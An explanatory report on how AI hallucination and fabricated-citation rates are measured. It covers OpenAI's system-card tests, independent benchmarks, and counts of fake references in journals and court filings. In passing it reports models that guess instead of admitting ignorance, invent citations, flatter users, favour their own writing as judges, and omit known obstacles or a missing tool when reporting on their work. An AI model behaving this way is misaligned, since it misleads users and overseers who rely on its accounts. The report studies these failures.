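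The table fits that explanation. On PersonQA, o3 left far fewer questions unanswered than o1, and it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It apparently had more factual knowledge than o1 but also guessed much more. Under AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate rose from 30% for o1 to 80% for o3.

Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the questions concern famous people or obscure ones, which greatly affects how often a model has to guess.

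### Checking real conversations claim by claim

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts from ChatGPT traffic because quiz questions don't show how many mistakes a model makes in a long answer. In its later tests of this kind, a grading model with web access checks each answer for factual errors. OpenAI then reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. Some of these tests count only major errors.

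The table combines OpenAI's results for GPT-5 with a later set from the GPT-5.2 system card, taken second-hand from Aigazine. The models in the earlier test could browse the web. Those in the later test probably could too, but this is only an inference from their low error rates.

| Published with | Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | On |
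| | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | On |
| | GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | On |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | On |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | Probably on |
| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | Probably on |
| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | Probably on |

The GPT-5 results also include the average number of correct claims per response, which was 7.7 for o3 and 7.2 for GPT-5 Thinking. Together with the error rates, these figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response and GPT-5 Thinking about 0.3. GPT-5 Thinking therefore made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones. This is consistent with it mostly leaving out doubtful claims, although it may also have corrected some and dropped others that were true. The change from o1 to o3 was roughly the reverse, with more correct claims and more wrong ones.

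GPT-5 Thinking appears twice in the table, once for each test. Its share of wrong claims is a quarter as high in the second test, but its share of responses with a major error is about one and a half times as high. A general improvement in the model would not normally move the two rates in opposite directions, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the way it counted claims or what it treated as a major error. Comparing o3's 12.7% in the first test with GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the second would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress.

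In the second test, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Aigazine puts GPT-5.2's improvement at 30% to 40%, which matches the fall from 8.8% to 5.8%. But GPT-5.2's error rates are only about 27% lower than GPT-5's for claims and 21% lower for responses, because part of its gain reversed the increase in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. TechYes quotes OpenAI as saying that the model makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that inaccuracies fell by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Neither percentage shows how many errors remain. A fall of 52.5% could be from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

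The next model came with a fuller description of the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in August, describes three sets of prompts:

- Prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- Conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors.
- Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

For each of the three prompt sets, OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower than Instant's on the medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets. In its description, OpenAI says the grading model had web access but doesn't say whether the tested models did.

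OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts because they tend to cause hallucinations, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) claims in its summary that Sol makes about 68% fewer factual errors, but according to its main text, the figure is the drop in responses with at least one error. A response that went from five errors to one would not count as an improvement on that measure.

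For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported only on conversations that users had flagged. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, with the largest gains when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI reports similar improvements for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their predecessors. It trained them with methods similar to Astra's, according to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

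Tests on flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is, because OpenAI collected those conversations from the failures of its earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each make an error on 10% of ordinary prompts, but on different prompts. If a test uses only prompts the old model failed on, the old model might fail again on 60% of them while the new one fails on its usual 10%. The new model would appear to make one-sixth as many errors, although the two are equally reliable in normal use.

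Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect should be smaller than this. It also can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because Sol did about equally well on the two sets that OpenAI didn't build from user complaints. The evidence for Astra is weaker because its card has no such comparison.

These results can't distinguish better knowledge from more caution, because OpenAI doesn't report how often the models declined to answer or left something out. Another test in Astra's card gives a hint. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Astra is much better than Sol at admitting this limitation, but a missing tool is easier to notice than an error in a date recalled from training.

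That kind of improvement may not last. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### What the figures for GPT-6.1 Terra count

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model meant mainly for operating computer software, on 26 October 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* promises a significant improvement in factuality, and the press reported that errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7%.

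These percentages come from an internal test whose prompts tend to cause errors, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). They compare GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-6.1 Terra when both use little reasoning. Adnkronos' *Al via GPT-6.1 Terra tra riduzione dei costi ed efficienza* describes them as shares of responses containing factual errors, so about one response in six to these prompts still had an error. This doesn't mean that one in six of the model's statements was false. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the result is specific to the test and may differ in everyday conversations.

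At maximum reasoning effort, the rate fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, which puts the older model at about 22.3%.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | ≈22.3% | 4.3% |

More reasoning cut both models' errors by more than half, which supports the case for chips that make computation cheaper. But the new model made fewer errors at low reasoning effort than the old one did at maximum effort, so training mattered at least as much.

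The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that OpenAI estimates a result of 4.3% is almost as good as those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Either the cheaper model now performs nearly as well as the most expensive ones, or the test has become too easy to distinguish them at that level of effort.

### The GPT-6 Luna reversal

Three days after Terra's release, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI published the error rates only in a chart.

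The update reached people who use ChatGPT without logging in, on the free plan, or on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their GPT-6 message allowance.

On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average answer shortened by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. OpenAI's length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder version of the test. HealthBench measures the general quality of an answer, so a lower score can reflect missing advice as well as false statements.

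The results don't establish whether the shorter answers caused the extra errors, because OpenAI changed the tone at the same time and may have changed other things. Shorter answers alone should reduce the share of responses with an error, but a model told to be brief might drop qualifications that had made its claims accurate.

The reversal shows that a gain in factuality can partly disappear within weeks while the product keeps its name. In August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covered two models, a new version in ChatGPT and the July version in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A published error rate is therefore useful to a customer only if it comes with the date of the version tested.

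### How GPT-5.5 could improve and still guess

GPT-5.5's results seem contradictory. OpenAI reported large drops in errors for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, but GPT-5.5 had just shown a hallucination rate of about 86% on AA-Omniscience, slightly above GPT-5's.

OpenAI compared its fast Instant models, while Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The questions differed even more than the models did, since much of what people ask ChatGPT is far easier than the questions in AA-Omniscience.

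The two rates can also differ widely for the same answers. Suppose users ask a model for 1,000 facts and it knows 990 of them. It guesses wrongly at nine of the other ten and admits it doesn't know the last one. By AA-Omniscience's measure, its hallucination rate is 90%, but only about 0.9% of its claims are false. If the next model knew 995 of the facts and guessed wrongly at the other five, its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, even though it made five false claims instead of nine.

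Similarly, GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience itself, despite its higher hallucination rate. GPT-5.4 came between them. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of roughly 50% and a hallucination rate close to 89%, which implies wrong answers to about 44% of all questions. The share of all questions answered wrongly moved in the same direction on this independent test as on OpenAI's own tests.

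Search, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow, widens the gap further. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at choosing when to search the web, which could reduce false answers in ChatGPT even if the model guesses just as often in a closed-book test.

The tests also differ in how easily a model can avoid a claim it might get wrong. Each AA-Omniscience question has one specific fact as its answer, so a model has to give an answer or decline. In a long answer, a model can leave out an exact date, and the rest still counts as correct. In describing its method, OpenAI doesn't explain how the grading model treats a claim marked "possibly". If the grading model ignores such claims, a tested model could lower its error rate by hedging more often.

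### How far to trust a developer's own figures

OpenAI has published several results that make its newer models look bad, including those for o3, GPT-5.1 and the October version of Luna, so it probably isn't simply hiding unfavourable measurements. But it chooses the prompts, the grading model and the comparisons, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the prompts are private.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that the system card contains almost no information about how OpenAI's internal hallucination test works and omits the number of test items. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports their criticism, along with OpenAI's statement that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and versions.

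The number of responses tested matters most for small differences. With 1,000 responses per model, the gap between GPT-5's 7.3% and GPT-5.2's 5.8% could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.2 points. With 10,000 responses, the margin would be about 0.7 points, making the gap convincing. Aigazine mentions thousands of prompts, so either is possible. Terra's fall from 53.6% to 16.7% is too large for the number of responses to matter much, unless the test was tiny.

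Machine grading is another source of error, and it matters more as models improve. If a grading model wrongly rejects one true claim in 200, it adds about half a percentage point to the measured error rate. That is small next to o3's 12.7% but would be more than half of GPT-5.2's 0.8%. Errors on this scale are possible, since HalluHard's grading model disagreed with people far more often than that. The grader may also miss false claims, which would make the models look better than they are. Comparisons between two models are less affected if the grader treats both alike.

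Changes to the tests are harder to work around. OpenAI reported results on PersonQA in 2025, on three sets of prompts in August 2026, and only on flagged conversations for Astra in September. For Terra, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again has a section on flagged conversations. Running a fixed set of old prompts on every new model would show long-term progress much more clearly, though there are good reasons to replace a test once models do well on it. Even a public test can give inconsistent results. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini on SimpleQA were 20% right and 79% wrong in the model's system card, but 24% and 75% in a later comparison.

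OpenAI's figures can't show whether system cards from Google or Anthropic would follow the same trend, and differences in prompts and grading would make the companies' percentages hard to compare. Independent testing on AA-Omniscience partly answers this. The share of all questions that the leading Google and Anthropic models answered wrongly also fell over time, so the general improvement isn't limited to OpenAI or to the tests it designed.

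## Invented references and court citations

OpenAI's changing tests make long-term trends hard to see, but two Stanford University researchers have tested new models with old prompts. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments and found that the newest models seldom invent academic references, a common fault in 2023. Over the same period, invented references have become more common in scientific papers and court filings. Both trends can be real because the number of invented references in circulation depends on how many people ask for references as well as on how often a model invents one.

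### Old experiments on new models

The 50 findings first appeared between late 2022 and late 2025 and cover subjects such as flattery of users, cultural bias and the handling of long texts. Queen and Zou ran each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date, took its value at 30 September 2026 and compared that with the effect in the original paper. They counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

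By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. For example, models no longer had much trouble counting letters or keeping to a correct answer when a user challenged it. But they had become more likely to praise whatever the user preferred and to favour their own writing when acting as judges, and they were worse at producing evenly spread random numbers.

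UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s report on the retest, puts the average life of the expired findings at about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems after about six weeks, but they kept describing Black women as resilient for more than three years. According to Queen and Zou's own summary, most of the 50 findings had either expired or clearly weakened within 15 months.

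The analysis has not been peer reviewed. Queen and Zou posted it online on 2 November 2026. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, argues that months of review would probably have made it out of date. His example is an April 2026 study that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

### From 55% to almost none

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely produced fake citations, though some other models still did. Turner describes the leading models' rate of fake citations as at or near zero.

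The results for these two models are stronger evidence than the label "expired". The finding could have expired while 11% of citations (a fifth of 55%) were still fake. The label also describes the trend across all the models, so the effect can remain strong in some of them.

The newer models were given the same prompts, so easier questions can't explain the drop, but a difference in tools could. ChatGPT could not search the web when Walters and Wilder tested it. If the newer models could, retrieval would account for part of the improvement, perhaps a large part, since search removed most of the incorrect citations on HalluHard's research questions.

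A lower share of fake citations also doesn't show whether a model knows more papers or guesses less. A model that listed ten works, five of them invented, could cut the share to zero by listing only the five real ones. A real citation doesn't guarantee a true sentence either, since in many of the failures on HalluHard the cited source existed but didn't support the claim.

The improvement is smaller for some kinds of fabrication. Queen and Zou class made-up software package names and hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened, not expired.

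Another measurement, from early 2026, seems to show no progress. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* describes GhostCite, a study by researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities in China. They had 13 models generate 375,440 references in 40 fields of computer science, checked whether the works existed, and found that every model had invented some.

| Model in the GhostCite study | Share of references invented |
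|---|---|
| DeepSeek (lowest) | 14.23% |
| Claude 4 | 21.84% |
| GPT-5 | 50.92% |
| Hunyuan (highest) | 94.93% |

GPT-5's 51% looks barely better than the 55% for GPT-3.5, but the prompts were different. The publication dates of the works matter a great deal too. Among generated references dated 2025, 98.75% were fake, presumably because the models had seen few or no papers from that year in training. A test with more recent works in it will produce a higher rate even if the model stays the same. The two percentages therefore don't belong on one trend line, whereas the 2026 retest can be compared directly with the 2023 result, apart from the question of search. (ZDNet Korea's article was itself written with the help of two language models, so its figures deserve some caution.)

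The more useful result from GhostCite is that models given the same task invented references at different rates. Hunyuan did so more than six times as often as DeepSeek, so no single rate describes "AI models", and someone who chose a bad model in 2025 benefited little from a better one being available.

### More fakes in journals and courts

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish his papers, according to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026). In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says one of these tools inserted a fake citation that got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

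He and his colleagues then checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers stayed at about 4 throughout 2023 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

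The timing suggests that wider use of the models mattered more than their quality. Topaz and colleagues note that a paper usually takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, which delays any effect of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a 200-day delay would end in June 2023, a year before the sharp rise began. Gradual adoption most likely explains the remaining year. The count was flat while people were using GPT-3.5, which invented more than half of its citations, and rose as better models replaced GPT-3.5.

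Language models may not be the only cause of the rise. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers, and changes in how databases index papers. Two authors appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references. That is less than 0.4% of the 4,046 fabricated references, so paper mills could explain much of the rise only if many more groups were doing the same.

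Other counts support this. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports on a *PNAS* study that found more than 1,100 suspected fake references in half a million papers, with the share rising between January 2023 and March 2026. The table below adds two counts of papers at computing conferences, one from a 2026 *Nature* feature and one from the GhostCite study.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
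|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers (Topaz and colleagues) | About 4 in 2023 | 56.9 in early 2026 |
| Papers with a suspected invented citation, three computing conferences (Nature) | About 0.3% in 2024 | 2.6% in 2025 |
| Papers with an invalid citation, leading AI and security conferences (GhostCite) | 0.89% on average, 2020–2024 | 1.61% in 2025 |

The increase GhostCite found looks much smaller than the others, partly because its count includes ordinary mistakes that people were already making before ChatGPT. The rate was at least 0.76% in 2020. Sixteen papers contained the same error in the title of one real paper, probably because researchers copied it from each other's reference lists.

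The figures for courts are weaker. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. These appear to be running totals, which would mean the tracker added about 1,400 cases in twelve months. But Voss doesn't name the tracker, and the hallucination rate in the headline conflicts with the rate Artificial Analysis published for the same model. The 1,598 figure is therefore unconfirmed, though only a very large error could make a fall look like an eightfold rise.

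Counting court cases also gives a case with one invented citation the same weight as a case with many. In one case Voss describes, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after citing 15 cases that didn't exist and making up eight quotations.

### How incidents can rise while the rate falls

The number of invented citations can rise even as a model invents them less often, if enough additional lawyers use it. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each ask a model for ten citations, and the model invents 5% of them. They receive 500 invented citations. If a few years later the model invents only 1%, but 10,000 lawyers each ask for ten citations, they receive 1,000 invented ones.

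Reported incidents can grow even faster. If judges and opposing lawyers catch 10% of 500 fakes in the first period and 20% of 1,000 in the second, the number they report rises from 50 to 200.

Older models raise the overall rate of fake citations. Suppose 90% of citations come from a new model that invents 0.5% of them and 10% come from an old one that invents 30%. Then 3.45% of all citations are fake, and almost nine in ten of the fakes come from the old model. Improving the new model further would hardly change the total. According to UA.News, Topaz told *Nature* that the increase in scientific papers probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones. Many people also use free services, and the free version of ChatGPT runs on GPT-6 Luna, not the GPT-6.1 Sol that did so well in the retest.

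Both counts ended before the newest models in the retest came out in September 2026. The count of biomedical papers ended in February of that year and the count of court cases in June. A paper published in February was probably written in 2025, with the help of whatever model its author had then. If the newest models have almost stopped inventing references, journals should start to show fewer of them in 2027, unless authors keep using older models.

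The number of known fake references also depends on how hard people look for them. Retraction Watch describes a paper on bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references didn't exist, which a librarian discovered by searching for them on a hunch. Of 30 reviewers who answered a survey in the GhostCite study, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. More checking of published papers would raise the number of known incidents, while more checking before publication would reduce the number of fakes in print, even if the models stayed the same. Some publishers now use software to find fake references, so the counts for journals may start to fall for that reason alone.

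Increased scrutiny affects the court figures more than the biomedical ones. Topaz and colleagues applied the same test to every paper in the archive, so their count didn't rise because more people were looking. A fake citation enters a public tracker only if somebody notices it and a court mentions it. After a few well-publicised fines, lawyers have a good reason to look up everything the other side cites.

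### What a rate would require

To estimate how often a model invents references from the number found in documents, a researcher would need a count of:

- all the references that came from a model, including the real ones
- the fakes that nobody noticed
- the fakes that authors removed before submitting the document
- the untraceable references that people would have produced without AI

The first is the hardest because documents seldom record which references came from a model, let alone the model's version or whether it could search the web. Lawyers who use legal research tools, for example, would have to be counted separately from those who use a general chatbot.

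Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would solve the problem of unnoticed fakes. Older documents can show how many untraceable references to expect without AI. In the GhostCite study, the share of papers with an invalid citation was 0.72 percentage points higher in 2025 than the average for the previous five years. The true excess may be larger, because ChatGPT was already available in two of those five years. If authors had taken references from a model in half of the 2025 papers, the excess would be about 1.4% of that half.

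Even that would be far below the rate at which the models invent references. In the same study, GPT-5 invented about half of the references it generated, but fewer than one in 60 conference papers from 2025 had an invalid citation. Most authors presumably chose most of their references themselves and deleted many of the fakes that models gave them, so the number of fakes in print depends on the authors' care as much as on the model.

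The company that serves a model could measure the rate more directly. It knows which version wrote each answer and whether that version used search, so it could take a random sample of the references in the model's answers and look each one up.
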